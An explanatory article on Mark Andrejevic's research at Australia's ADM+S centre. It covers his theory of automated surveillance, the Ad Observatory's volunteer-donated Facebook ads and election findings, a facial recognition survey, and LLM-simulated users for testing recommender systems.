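# Mark Andrejevic's work in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society

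## His position in the centre and the theory he brought to it

Mark Andrejevic is Professor of Media Studies at Monash University in Melbourne and a chief investigator in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which began work in 2020. The Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal body, funds the centre. A chief investigator is a senior researcher named in an ARC grant as responsible for part of the research. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions that people would otherwise make. UNSW, one of the member universities, cited as examples the choice of articles in a social media feed and Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which the welfare agency Centrelink used to identify people it suspected of cheating.

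Such systems depend on data capture, in which devices and platforms record people's behaviour, faces or surroundings, often as a by-product of use. ADM+S cites a company that gathered photos people had posted for social purposes and marketed facial recognition to the police.

The centre's budget is usually given as A$71 million, and Dela Cruz (2021), in *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence*, wrote of "grants of up to" that sum. Less than half of it is federal money. According to UNSW, the government committed A$31.8 million over seven years, and universities and partner organisations promised A$39.3 million in funding and in-kind support, for a total of A$71.1 million. Work started in August 2020, the official launch followed on 7 December 2021, and, according to UNSW's *Automated Decision-Making and Society*, the funding ends in 2027.

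RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the centre. Eight other Australian universities had nodes when it launched. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the centre has eight universities in total, along with 20 partner organisations and 230 members. The partners include the public broadcaster ABC, the telecommunications company Telstra, the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch and Google Australia.

The centre divides its work into four research programs. Data covers how organisations collect, store and circulate the information that automated systems run on. Machines covers how values such as fairness and explanation should enter the design of these systems. Institutions covers law, regulation and markets, and People covers how humans make, use and reinvent the systems. Four focus areas where automation already matters a good deal cut across the programs: news and media, mobilities, health, and social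 services.

In late 2019 Monash University quoted Andrejevic, in *Monash researchers to explore automated decision-making technologies in new ARC centre*, on his two upcoming roles, co-leading the Data program and overseeing the centre's activity at Monash. ADM+S's *Executive Committee* page still listed him in 2026 as a lead of the Data program, alongside Jean Burgess, the centre's associate director, and Anthony McCosker. In 2025 he sat on the 16-member Executive Committee, which oversees projects, staffing and budgets, and co-chaired the Research Training and Capability Development Committee with Heather Horst and Mark Sanderson. He is not listed as leading a focus area; Burgess leads News and Media, the one closest to Andrejevic's own field.

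These roles give him a say in how the centre spends its money and trains its researchers, but they do not make its output his own. Julian Thomas directs the centre, and on many projects Andrejevic is one of several chief investigators. For example, ADM+S's *Is Pricing Discriminatory* describes a study of whether online insurers' pricing algorithms treat some groups unfairly. Kelly Lewis of Monash leads the study, and Andrejevic is part of the team.

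Andrejevic had studied surveillance for many years before he joined the centre. According to his ADM+S profile, he has written four monographs and more than 90 articles and chapters, and previously held posts at the University of Queensland and the University of Iowa. Some of his earlier work was empirical. From 2010 to 2014, according to Monash University, he held an A$390,000 ARC fellowship to investigate public attitudes to the collection of personal information online. At the centre, though, he is best known for his theoretical work.

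### The cascading logic of automation

Andrejevic set out the main concepts in a short article, *Automating Surveillance* (2019), and then in a book, *Automated Media* (Andrejevic, 2020). By automated media he means communication and information technologies in which computer code shapes how information is produced, distributed and used. His central claim is that automating one stage of this process creates pressure to automate the next, which he calls a cascading logic.

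The process starts with capture, in which phones, smart speakers, cameras and online platforms continuously record what people do, without anyone deciding to make each record. This produces more information than any staff could read, so software has to sort it and search it for correlations. The software generates a stream of predictions, which are useful only while there is still time to act on them, so the response tends to be automated as well.

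The first link in this chain is stronger than the second, and Andrejevic's wording reflects this. In the 2019 article he writes that "only" automated processing can handle such quantities of information, whereas automated response follows "increasingly". The need for automated processing follows almost directly from the volume of information. Whether the response is also automated depends on what an institution chooses to do with a prediction, since a bank or a police force can instead give a score to an employee and let her decide.

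Failures in automated systems also lead to more data collection, much as successes do. When a targeted advertisement misses, or a predictive policing system fails to anticipate a crime, people usually conclude that the data were incomplete and collect more.

In the introduction to *Automated Media*, Andrejevic compares this with the history of the factory. Machines could take over manual work only after managers had broken it down into standard, repetitive motions. He sees something similar happening to communication. Online application forms, course software that sets quizzes and calculates grades, and short posts in fixed formats all cut expression into pieces that a program can process. He calls this social de-skilling, and he thinks it erodes the kind of judgement that cannot be broken down in this way.

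The remaining obstacle is the person, or "the subject" in Andrejevic's vocabulary, who is unpredictable and often does not know what she wants. He opens with Ray Kurzweil, the futurist and Google employee, who collects records of his late father to build an AI he can talk to. Kurzweil expects it to be "more like my father than my father would be". Andrejevic draws on psychoanalysis to argue that if gaps and inconsistencies are part of what makes someone a person, a perfectly consistent copy does not preserve the person.

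Andrejevic uses four terms to describe how control works under these conditions. He develops them in contrast to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether the guard in the central tower is looking. In the philosopher Michel Foucault's reading, the inmates end up policing themselves, so the guard has to do very little actual watching. Automated surveillance, by contrast, depends on a great deal of watching, and the people being watched need not know about it.

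Pre-emption is intervention against a predicted act before it happens. The panopticon works by deterrence, which relies on people restraining themselves, whereas pre-emption applies force from outside. For example, a sign warning of a speed camera deters speeding, while a self-driving car that will not exceed the limit pre-empts it. Andrejevic's own examples range from predictive policing to drone strikes, and Fitzgerald (2025) draws on his account in discussing state violence in *Death by Data*.

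Operationalism is the preference for acting over explaining. A visible camera warns whoever sees it, whereas an operational system dispatches a patrol car without warning, and nobody needs a theory of why the suspect was about to offend.

Environmentality, a term he takes from Foucault by way of the sociologist Jennifer Gabrys, means governing people by changing their surroundings rather than their inner motives. It rearranges the news feed, the billboard or the street around them so that some actions become easier and others harder.

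Framelessness is the lack of any prior limit on what counts as relevant. Data mining looks for correlations that nobody expected, so any rule about what to ignore might discard a useful one. In principle, therefore, no room, sensor or type of information is excluded. Andrejevic does not believe that anyone can achieve framelessness. A system that foresaw every eventuality would need infinite data, and a system with less would have to leave something out, which would give it a frame. He is interested in the continuing efforts of companies and governments to approach it.

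The grouping of the terms changed slightly between the article and the book. In the article, operationalism, environmentality and framelessness are the three characteristics of automated surveillance, and they serve pre-emption. In the book, pre-emption is also one of the "biases" of automation, and framelessness has its own chapter.

### One advertisement, step by step

The theory is easiest to follow in advertising. In *The Droning of Experience*, Andrejevic (2015) had already discussed apps that generate data on people's feelings to categorise and target them. The 2019 article cites a leaked claim Facebook made to advertisers that it could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "anxious".

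Suppose someone uses a free app to log her sleep and mood. In the capture step, the app records that she opened it at two in the morning on four nights this week, rated her mood as low and scrolled for forty minutes. A model then compares this pattern with those of earlier users and puts her chance of buying a sleep remedy at 0.5 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for the average user. If the seller makes A$40 on each sale, showing her the advertisement is worth 20 cents, compared with 4 cents for the average user. (The figures are invented.) In the third step, an automated system compares the 20 cents with what other advertisers would gain from the same space and shows her the advertisement for the sleep remedy.

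The advertisement is pre-emptive because it arrives before she looks for a remedy. No one at the company knows or needs to know why she is awake, and her feed has changed without any attempt to change her habits. If she ignores the advertisement, that becomes another data point, and perhaps a reason to start recording her typing speed as well.

Researchers can test much of this account. They can compare what the app records with what it needs to function, and check whether the score predicts purchases better than age and postcode do. They can count how many of the resulting decisions a person reviews. They can also find out whether advertisers with poor results buy more data or give up, which would directly test the feedback loop. The main difficulty is access, because often only the user sees the advertisement. The Australian Ad Observatory, a team project at the centre, gets around this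 by having volunteers share what appears on their devices.

Other parts of the theory are interpretations that no dataset could confirm, such as the claims that a person consists partly of her inconsistencies and that a company's demand for data expresses a fantasy of total knowledge. Readers who accept such claims do so because the claims make sense of many scattered cases. Social de-skilling is easier to test. Researchers could measure whether people who hand a judgement over to software become worse at making it, but the book's introduction relies on examples instead.

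### Criticism of the book

Reviewing the book in the Nordic journal *MedieKultur*, Svensson (2020) could not tell whether it was a warning about the future or a description of the present, and thought a description would need more empirical backing. He found the metaphor of the cascade somewhat deterministic, and likened it to school anti-drug campaigns in which a first puff of marijuana leads straight to heroin. In his own research on algorithms in a newsroom, automation involved constant negotiation, and the people whose tasks it affected continued to deliberate about them. He acknowledged that journalism may not be representative.

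Svensson's further complaint, that the technology in the book always seems to work perfectly, is less convincing. Andrejevic says repeatedly that total capture is impossible, and failed predictions are part of his mechanism. But if accurate and inaccurate predictions both lead to more data collection, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. The newsroom evidence is a stronger objection because it bears on the link between processing and response, where the argument was already weakest. One newsroom cannot refute a general tendency, but it does suggest that the last step depends on an institution's professional norms and on who has the standing to object, and that the cascade is better understood as a pressure on institutions than as a law.

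A reading group at Tampere University in Finland came to a similar view. In *Subjektin katoamisen uhkakuvat* (roughly, "Threatening visions of the subject's disappearance"), Tolonen, Haara and colleagues wrote that the book presents technology as an autonomous force that shapes society. They objected to its one-sided examples and its neglect of existing research on how flimsy many technological utopias are. They also found its treatment of resistance thin. In their reading, Andrejevic allows that people who use language to make meaning can still push back, but near the end he concludes that the battle is already lost and that change would probably take some kind of catastrophe. They would have liked him to ask how residents or city planners might limit the data that a "smart" city collects. They still judged the book's core a valid and timely critique of power, especially Andrejevic's insistence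 on asking who benefits from data collection and who decides what to collect.

### Digital twins and generative AI

*Automated Media* came out before ChatGPT, but its opening case, a machine that converses using a dead man's records, is close to what people now do with chatbots. At a conference on platform economies in New York in April 2024, Andrejevic spoke on a panel about digital twins, which are virtual models that exchange data with a physical object or place. ADM+S's *Automated Societies* podcast describes them as a way to monitor, simulate and even modulate the real world through comprehensive, real-time data capture. This is very nearly the cascade, applied to buildings and supply chains. Thomas and Burgess gave the keynote on generative AI at the same conference.

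ADM+S also lists Andrejevic as a chief investigator on a project, led by Ellie Rennie and Jason Potts of RMIT, that compares standard AI tools with customised versions inside organisations. The centre's most general statement about such tools comes from its directors, Thomas and Burgess, who wrote in the 2025 annual report that the uptake of generative AI in Australia largely follows existing social and economic inequalities. That finding grew out of the centre's research on digital inclusion and concerns access to the technology, whereas Andrejevic's theory is mostly about what the technology takes from its users.

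## Observing targeted advertising through volunteers' devices

Researchers have to see automated advertisements before they can test Andrejevic's account of them. Most advertisements on social media are dark ads, which only the people they target can see. Unlike newspaper advertisements, which also reach readers the buyer did not have in mind and are kept in libraries, dark ads appear on personal devices and may disappear within minutes.

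Andrejevic, Fordyce and colleagues (2020), in *Unregulated and Segmented Dark Ads on Social Media*, explained why advertising rules are hard to enforce when ads are targeted. Advertisers may test hundreds or thousands of versions of an ad against one another, so a regulator has no single text to examine. Recipients cannot tell who else received the ad they saw, and advertisers can pick the people least likely to object. During the 2019 federal election, for example, the Liberal Party used Facebook's targeting to falsely tell people interested in particular types of vehicle that Labor would raise taxes on those vehicles.

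An ad with harmless content can reach people in a discriminatory pattern, even if nobody intended it. The watchdog AlgorithmWatch bought job ads on Google and Facebook without targeting any particular audience. The platforms showed the ad for truck drivers to almost 5,000 men and 386 women, and the one for childcare workers to more than 6,400 women and 258 men.

Platforms offer ad libraries, searchable archives of the advertisements they carry, as a remedy. In 2020 Facebook's Australian library broke down the audience for political ads by gender and location but gave no audience details for commercial ads. Researchers at New York University had also found political ads that were missing from the library.

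The researchers want observability, meaning that outsiders should be able to see systematically what a platform's automated systems do without relying on the platform's own disclosures. Scimex's *Advance Australia uses old news to spread malinformation through advertising campaigns* lists four benchmarks from the ADM+S team. Outsiders should be able to observe published ads systematically, collect information about the advertisers, link each ad to the demographics of the people who saw it, and follow the order in which ads appear in a feed. A good ad library could meet the first two, but the others require information from the people who see the ads. The team collects this through data donation, in which volunteers install a tool that shares with researchers what a platform shows them.

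### The pilot study

Andrejevic led the first Australian version of this work with colleagues in Monash's Automated Society Working Group. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), a consumer body, funded it and published the report in 2021, though the report is dated December 2020.

The group adapted a browser extension that the American news organisation ProPublica had built to collect political ads. ProPublica's version recorded nothing about the person who saw each ad, and its volunteers came from a largely progressive readership. The Monash group added a short demographic questionnaire and recruited paid participants to reflect Australia's range of incomes, ages, genders and regions. The cost limited the sample to 136 people.

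The volunteers donated more than 10,000 ads, which research assistants sorted by subject. Men received about three times as many technology ads as women, and the ratio for finance ads was almost as high. Women received more of the health and clothing ads. The final sample had more men than intended, which may explain some of the lean towards men. In smaller groups, one heavy user could determine the result. Andrejevic and colleagues suspected that an apparent link between Labor voters and alcohol ads might come from one person who liked whiskey. They presented the study as a proof of concept.

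The interviews showed that people can often guess why they saw an ad but have no way of checking. One woman, who had been searching for resources for her autistic child, had not noticed how many ads for special education programs she was getting until she scrolled back through them with a researcher. Another participant believed that Facebook was listening through her phone's microphone, an explanation the researchers describe as debunked.

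### How the browser plugin worked

The working group took its tool to ADM+S, where Daniel Angus of Queensland University of Technology (QUT) and the data engineer Abdul Obeid rebuilt it. Andrejevic chaired the launch of the Australian Ad Observatory on 6 October 2021, and ADM+S's *The Australian Ad Observatory Project* lists him as lead investigator in a team of 20.

In the transcript of the launch, ADM+S's *News and Media Symposium* (2021), Obeid demonstrates the process. Volunteers add the plugin to Chrome, Firefox or Edge, agree to a consent form and answer questions about education, languages, party preference, employment and income. They then use Facebook as usual. The plugin checks each post in their news feed for the "Sponsored" label that Facebook puts on ads, and sends the researchers copies of only the posts that have it. Volunteers can review every ad they have donated.

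Each record contains the ad's text, images and advertiser, the time, and the volunteer's answers to demographic questions. It also includes Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanation, which lists some of the criteria for showing the ad. Software then extracts any text inside the images and looks for known logos, so that researchers can search for a political party's emblem as well as its name.

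During the pilot, Facebook inserted invisible letters into the word "Sponsored" in the page's code, so people saw the normal label but programs read something like "SpSonSsoSredS". Screen readers for blind users read the garbled version aloud. The developers had to repair the tool each time Facebook changed its method. *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report* (Angus, Obeid and colleagues, 2024), which Andrejevic co-authored, attributes a drop in collection in July 2022 and gaps in September and October to such changes. About a third of the people who signed up never donated anything, apparently because Facebook gave them a version of the page that the plugin could not read.

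The plugin also missed everything on phones and other platforms, which was a serious gap because younger people in particular mostly use social media on their phones.

By the end of 2023 the project had collected 357,849 unique ads from more than 2,000 participants, according to ADM+S's *Findings from the largest collection of online targeted advertisements revealed* (2024). The most detailed figures are in the technical report and cover the year to 6 December 2022. In that time volunteers made 728,925 observations of 279,450 distinct ads, counting each appearance of an ad in one person's feed as one observation.

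The number of people who saw an advertiser's ads rose with the number of observations, roughly as follows:

observers = 0.16 × observations + 2.15

For a large advertiser, this means about six observations for each person reached. Angus and colleagues grouped the ads by advertiser, so the six could be different ads from the same company, though they interpret the figure as a user seeing an ad six times on average. The conservation group WWF Australia is close to this ratio, with 2,514 observations by 423 people. Ads from the clothing company Snag Tights reached only 98 people but were observed 1,069 times, or about eleven times per person, which suggests a narrower audience.

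The volunteers resembled the ABC's online audience, which is older, better educated and further to the left than the Australian population. Many had joined after the ABC linked to the plugin in its coverage of the 2022 election. Women under 45 and some rural areas were under-represented. Most contributors gave fewer than 1,000 ads, but one gave 25,788, about 3.5 per cent of the year's total. Statistical weighting can correct for some of these imbalances, but it cannot recover ads aimed at people who never joined.

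### Gambling, alcohol and environmental claims

The team used the collection for separate case studies, each with its own researchers. Andrejevic worked on gambling with César Albarrán-Torres and Robbie Fordyce, and on scams with Christopher O'Neill.

Gambling ads show how much the results depend on classification. A first search for words such as "pokies", "jackpot" and "casino" returned 42,693 ads, including charity raffles and a horoscope that hinted at a lottery win. The researchers then searched for operators on the official state and territory registers. This search was more precise, but by design it could not find illegal operators, and some ads turned out to be using the branding of legal companies. The researchers therefore combined the registers with a scored keyword search and checked where the ads' links led.

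In the best-known result, the plugin captured four ads for Bitstarz, an offshore casino that cannot legally operate or advertise in Australia. The ads featured Australian flags, and the accompanying data indicated that Facebook had served them to someone in Australia. The ABC reported the finding in 2023. These ads show that Facebook's controls failed, but not how often this happens. The scam research similarly found more than a hundred unlawful ads with doctored pictures of celebrities. Many of the ads promised forbidden or hidden knowledge.

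To study alcohol advertising, Nicholas Carah and Lauren Hayden started from a list of 263 producers and retailers, which was workable because a few companies dominate the industry. In the year to December 2022, they found 2,624 distinct alcohol ads, which volunteers saw a total of 7,568 times, about 1 per cent of all the ad views recorded. ADM+S estimates that the industry runs almost 40,000 unique ads a year on Facebook and Meta's other platforms, so the volunteers probably saw only a small share of them.

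The same release states that alcohol companies use the platforms' systems to target high-risk drinkers more often. To show this, researchers would need to know how much each person drinks, but the questions Obeid demonstrated at the launch did not cover that, so the claim presumably also draws on other research.

Christine Parker, Loup Cellard and Julian Bagnara studied environmental claims in ads. They searched using 27 terms and found 19,707 unique ads from 5,430 advertisers. They could not check them all by hand, so they concentrated on the largest advertisers, who accounted for about 70 per cent of observations, and discarded irrelevant ads. This left 8,963 ads from 482 advertisers. These ads all had green themes, but they were not necessarily misleading, and some came from government agencies and environmental groups. ADM+S later described a "substantial amount" of the claims as false,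 unsubstantiated or vague, categories that differ considerably in seriousness.

ADM+S reported that ads for unhealthy food often used child-oriented themes and appeared to appeal directly to children. The observatory had no participants under 18, so its data can show what such ads look like and which adults received them, but not whether children did.

### The 2022 election

The observatory's first large test was the federal election of May 2022, when it had about 1,700 volunteers. The researchers looked for political ads that lacked the authorisation statement that Australian law requires. ADM+S's *Monitoring Election Advertising on Facebook*, which lists Angus and Axel Bruns as the researchers, reported no significant or widespread dark ad campaign. It added that the team could see only what its volunteers saw and had no access to mobile-only ads.

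According to the same page, the team could trace every political ad it saw to an authorised source. This seems to conflict with the technical report, which describes an ad that displayed the logos of Labor, the Greens and the Liberal National Party and pointed to a website without proper disclosure. The logo-detection software detected the ad, and ABC journalists linked the website to a One Nation candidate, whom the party then disendorsed. Angus and Andrejevic's 2025 article in The Diplomat, *Dark Ads Challenge Truth and Democracy in Australia*, also mentions "instances of undisclosed political ads" in 2022. The accounts are consistent if the conclusion is that there were isolated breaches but no sign of a large campaign.

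The panel of 1,700 people would probably have picked up a nationwide campaign. But its members were mostly older, left-leaning desktop users, so it could easily have missed a campaign aimed at young conservative voters on their phones in a few outer-suburban seats.

### Phones and the 2025 election

In 2020 the Monash group judged a phone version infeasible, because Facebook's app is closed to outside software and phone operating systems restrict what one app can record from another. By 2025 the team had built one, the Mobile Online Advertising Toolkit (MOAT), with the Australian Internet Observatory, a national research infrastructure project that develops tools for studying online platforms. MOAT captures ads as people use Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In notes on a talk by Angus, *Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising* (2025), Bruns contrasts MOAT with apps that record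 the whole screen. MOAT keeps only the ads, which protects the privacy of participants and their friends.

Angus led the study of the 2025 federal election, and QUT (2026) announced the report on 24 March 2026. Andrejevic's part is clearest in two earlier publications he co-authored on the same data, an article in April 2025 and a Senate submission that September. This time the researchers recruited 106 people in key electorates and paid them with money from the McKinnon Foundation. The participants donated 22,370 ads. The submission gives the collection period as two weeks in one passage and four in another, and ADM+S gave it as four weeks in its account of Angus's evidence to the Senate.

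Published figures for the political share of these ads range from under 2 per cent to 3 per cent. *What political ads are Australians seeing online* (Angus, Parker and colleagues, 2025), published on 28 April, five days before the vote, gives the lowest figure. *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Information Integrity* (Angus, Andrejevic and colleagues, 2025) gives the final count as 580 political ads out of 22,370, or 2.6 per cent. The Point's *Perfectly legal to lie report exposes gaps in political ad laws* (2026) gives the published report's figure as 3 per cent, presumably the same result rounded up. The early estimate was too low because most of the political ads appeared in the last days of the campaign. According to Bruns, the share was 5 per cent on Facebook, 2 per cent on Instagram and almost nothing on TikTok.

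The study's main concern was astroturfing, in which an organised interest presents itself as a grassroots movement. Mums for Nuclear, for example, had fewer than 600 followers but spent between A$49,000 and A$61,500 on Meta ads, which received more than 1.2 million impressions. Ads from Australians for Natural Gas showed tradespeople and families praising gas, but the conservative Coalition's internal pollster had authorised them. The pro-nuclear group Energy for Australians took almost the same name as an existing anti-nuclear campaign, Energy for Australia.

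The sources disagree about how common such ads were. QUT's release says third-party groups "dominated" political advertising, and the April article reports roughly one third-party ad for every party ad. But the Senate submission attributes only 7 per cent of the 580 political ads to third parties. That is about 40 ads, or fewer than one for every two participants, and some came from genuine community groups.

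The submission's figure is the best guide to what participants saw, because it gives an explicit count. "Dominated" may refer to spending. In Bruns's notes, unaffiliated advocacy groups together spent more on Facebook ads than either Labor or the Coalition. No single group came close to the major parties' spending. The submission describes the conservative lobby group Advance Australia as a rival to the major parties, but it estimates that Advance spent A$1.0–1.6 million and each party just over A$9 million, counting the parties' state and local pages.

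These spending figures, and much of the other evidence on astroturfing, come from PoliDashboard, a Canadian tool that compiles data from Meta's ad library. ABC journalists uncovered some of the political connections. Angus and colleagues argue in their submission that the ads would have remained largely invisible without tools like MOAT. That is true of who received the ads and what else was in their feeds. But the ad library showed that these groups existed and roughly what they spent, which could not have been learned from 40 ads from 106 phones.

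The researchers also found misleading claims from both major parties, often about the cost of living, and more extreme ones from minor parties. The Point cites an unsubstantiated claim by Trumpet of Patriots that China was preparing a ground invasion.

The two election studies are too different to show that covert advertising rose sharply between 2022 and 2025. The first looked mainly for ads without authorisation. Astroturf ads often carry a valid authorisation, with a name and street address that don't show voters who is paying, so the 2022 study could have missed them. The studies also used different devices and very different samples. Neither covers unpaid posts, which MOAT excludes by design and which, according to the 2026 report, campaigners preferred because they are harder to track.

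### Groups or individuals?

The observatory's findings so far look more like targeting by group than the world the ACCAN report warned of, in which everyone receives their own secret messages. The most common criteria in Facebook's explanations were age and gender, and location. Interests came third, and education, relationship status and employment appeared rarely. Some advertisers also reached a broad public. WWF Australia's ads reached 423 observers, about a third of everyone who donated any ads in 2022.

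Another ADM+S project that used a plugin in volunteers' browsers, the Australian Search Experience, also found little personalisation. People who entered the same generic search queries mostly got similar results, contrary to the popular idea that each user is in a separate filter bubble.

However, the two results concern different systems. A search engine has a strong reason to give everyone the same good answer to a simple question, whereas an advertiser pays to reach some people and avoid others. Generic queries also leave out the searches where personal history might matter most. The plugin recorded 324,868 different Facebook interest labels, some of them extremely specific. Together the findings count against the claim that platforms individually tailor everything people see, but they don't show whether a smaller number of ads target vulnerable people. That is the more serious worry,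 and the one a modest panel of volunteers is least equipped to investigate.

Even a perfect record of who saw which ad would not explain why they saw it. The observatory found that women received more ads for "buy now, pay later" loans than men. The lender may have asked for women, Facebook's software may have favored women because they click on such ads more often, or women may have visited more of the shops that offer these loans. Facebook's explanations help only in part, since the company decides what to include in them, and using them means relying again on platform disclosure, which data donation was supposed to end. AlgorithmWatch's method is better suited to this question. It bought the job ads itself and requested no particular audience, so it could attribute the skew to the platforms.

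The effects of the ads are harder to observe. The tools record that an ad appeared on a screen but not whether the person read it, and nothing in the data links it to a later bet, purchase or vote. This hardly matters for enforcing a ban on illegal casino ads, since the ad is itself the offence. But Andrejevic argues that automated systems act on people before they have made up their minds, and to test that, researchers would have to follow what people do after the ad appears.

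## A survey on facial recognition and simulations of recommender systems

Andrejevic led a national survey of attitudes to facial recognition technology (FRT), software that identifies a person or confirms their identity from an image of their face. At ADM+S, he heads a project in which simulated people respond to recommender systems, software that selects and ranks content for each user.

### The 2024 survey

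The survey came from a separate project, "When Your Face is Your ID", which ran from January 2020 to December 2025. Monash University lists Andrejevic as the project's primary chief investigator. The ARC funded it through a Discovery Project grant, not through the centre, but the project and the centre overlap in people and subject. Christopher O'Neill, who worked with Andrejevic on scam ads for the Ad Observatory, co-wrote the survey report, and the centre's Data program also studies data-driven surveillance.

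Andrejevic wrote the report *Australian public attitudes to facial recognition technology* with O'Neill, Neil Selwyn and Xin Gu of Monash, and Gavin Smith and Pat O'Malley of the Australian National University. They surveyed 2,006 adults in April and May 2024 and describe the sample as nationally representative.

Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology* reports that almost three-quarters of respondents said they knew little about the technology, and only one in twenty said they knew a lot. The headline goes further than these figures, because respondents estimated their own knowledge and were not tested on it.

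On the technology in general, 43.5 per cent were in favour and 30.8 per cent against, as Biometric Update's *Australians support facial recognition for govt use but not in shops* reported. That leaves about a quarter undecided. Support varied far more from one use to another:

| Use of facial recognition | Support (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Identifying victims of disaster or war | 80 |
| Police catching criminal suspects | 75 |
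| Age checks for online gambling | 61 |
| Access to government services | 57 |
| Age checks for online pornography | 51 |
| Tracking workers' location and productivity | 16 |
| Tracking and targeting shoppers | 15 |

Another 18 per cent opposed its use for government services. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 51 per cent for pornography does not show that a majority of Australians are in favour. The other figures in the table are too far from half for this to matter.

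### What uninformed answers can show

Support for FRT ranged from 15 to 80 per cent depending on the use, which suggests that respondents were not just guessing or reacting to a vague feeling about the technology. Still, people can answer questions about a technology they have hardly thought about, and different wording might have changed their answers. Much of the variation may reflect their views of the institutions involved. Respondents placed high trust in the police and the healthcare sector, while trust was lowest in retailers (19 per cent) and technology companies such as Google and Facebook (17 per cent). Someone who trusts the police and dislikes being followed around a shop could answer most of the questions without knowing how FRT works.

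The retail figure also comes from a question only about tracking and targeting shoppers. Someone who objects to that could well accept a shop using FRT to recognise people it has banned for violence.

Lack of knowledge matters more for the question about accuracy. According to Biometric Update, 58.7 per cent of respondents considered FRT accurate and only 3.9 per cent considered it inaccurate. But accuracy depends on the task. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored record, while a camera at a stadium may compare every visitor with a long watch list. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different faces once in 10,000 comparisons. With a list of 1,000 people, and treating the comparisons as independent, the chance of a false match for each innocent visitor is

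1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.095

or almost one in ten. (The error rate is invented.) People who know FRT mainly from unlocking their phones could reasonably call it accurate and still be badly wrong about the stadium.

The most striking result is that 90 per cent of respondents wanted to know when and where FRT was being used on them and to have the chance to consent. It is easy to say yes to this in a survey, but it conflicts with supporting police use of FRT to catch suspects, which 75 per cent did. At least 65 per cent must have given both answers. Police cannot ask a suspect in a crowd for consent, and to find him they have to scan everyone else. Respondents may have meant to exempt the police, or they may not have noticed the conflict.

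The survey therefore gives good evidence that Australians distinguish between uses of facial recognition, but weaker evidence of how much they would accept after learning more about it. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of a sample a short briefing before the questions. Public education is the first of the report's seven recommendations.

The survey also treats each purpose separately, which would be a problem even if respondents were better informed, because a shop can use the same cameras to look for banned customers today and to measure how long everyone spends in front of the shampoo tomorrow. This open-endedness is close to what Andrejevic calls framelessness. Public support for one purpose is a useful guide only if something restricts the system to that purpose.

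### Recommender systems and public service media

Andrejevic is listed first among the 21 team members of the centre's project "Evaluating Automated Cultural Curating and Ranking Systems with Synthetic Data". The synthetic data are records of simulated users, used in place of data about real people. The project's partners are the ABC, New York University's Centre for Responsible AI and the University of Amsterdam. The team also has two projects with the music-streaming company Deezer.

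The team wants to know whether ranking systems could take account of cultural and civic values as well as commercial ones. ADM+S's examples are better representation of artists of colour on streaming platforms and more visibility for information of public interest. According to the project summary published by QUT, the team also aims to establish when synthetic data are appropriate for evaluating automated systems.

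The team is working with the ABC on news recommendation. In mid-2025 it held a workshop where ABC collaborators and international experts tested its prototypes. The work includes a recommender that draws on detailed user personas and whose decisions can be audited. It also includes a framework for matching content to how much mental effort a person will tolerate.

Commercial platforms can personalise what they show to keep each user watching, but public broadcasters are also supposed to provide a shared experience for the whole country. This tension was on the agenda of a week of events in Melbourne in March 2026, which Andrejevic organised with Georgina Born of University College London, Fernando Diaz of Carnegie Mellon University and James Meese of RMIT. The event page, ADM+S's *Public Service Media in the Platform Era*, also raised the question of whether public service media should expand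 to include social media, search and applications built on language models.

About 60 people attended a public panel at the State Library of Victoria on 10 March, according to ADM+S's *International summit on the future of public service media* (2026). The summit two days later included speakers from the ABC, New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ and the European Broadcasting Union. The organisers planned a larger meeting in London for 3–4 September 2026. The British Academy's *Public Service Media in the Platform Era* lists Andrejevic as one of the London meeting's five organisers and says the meeting was meant to prepare for coordinated international action.

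### How simulated users test a recommender

A broadcaster that wants to change its rankings cannot learn much about the effects from its old records, because they contain people's reactions only to what the old system showed them. Data donation has the same limitation, since nobody can rerun the volunteers' week with a different feed. Simulation is a cheap substitute for a live experiment, which would measure the effects but takes time and money and requires control of the platform.

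Researchers first build a profile by having a language model summarise a real person's tastes and habits from her history, such as the books she bought and the ratings she gave. They then ask the model to act as that person and show it a list of recommended items. The model picks one, or rates or ranks them all, and the program logs the response. After many rounds with many profiles, the researchers have a synthetic record of behaviour they can use to compare ranking methods.

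The final step is to score the rankings. A common measure of accuracy is nDCG, which gives more credit the higher the right item appears. If only one item is right and it appears in position r, then

nDCG = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

so first place scores 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33.

Diversity needs a different measure. One option is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of a user's choices that fall in topic i. A user who opens ten sport stories scores 0, and one who opens two stories on each of five topics scores 2.32. To measure shared experience, a broadcaster could count how many stories two randomly chosen users both saw. It could then run the same simulated users through its current ranking and through one that moves regional news up the page, and compare the scores. Somebody still has to decide which topics to count and how much diversity is worth in lost clicks.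 Burgess led a 2025 article on "diversity" as a keyword in the politics of cultural recommender systems.

The project's simulation papers so far deal with the earlier problem of whether simulated users resemble real ones. They use shopping and film-rating data, not news. Computer scientists at RMIT wrote them, and Andrejevic is not an author.

### The personality-driven simulator

In *PUB*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) built simulated shoppers from Amazon reviews. The full dataset has 571.54 million interactions from 1996 to 2023, and they removed users and items with fewer than 20 interactions. Their program calculates statistics for each user, such as how regularly she buys, and adds information about the products. A language model then estimates her scores on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, purchases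 across many categories count towards openness, and frequent use of words like "we" and "gift" counts towards extraversion. The simulated user makes choices based on these traits.

In the main test, each simulated user repeatedly chose from ten items: one that the real user later bought and nine that the program picked at random. Ma and colleagues compared the simulated and real purchases using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.31, which they describe as close alignment.

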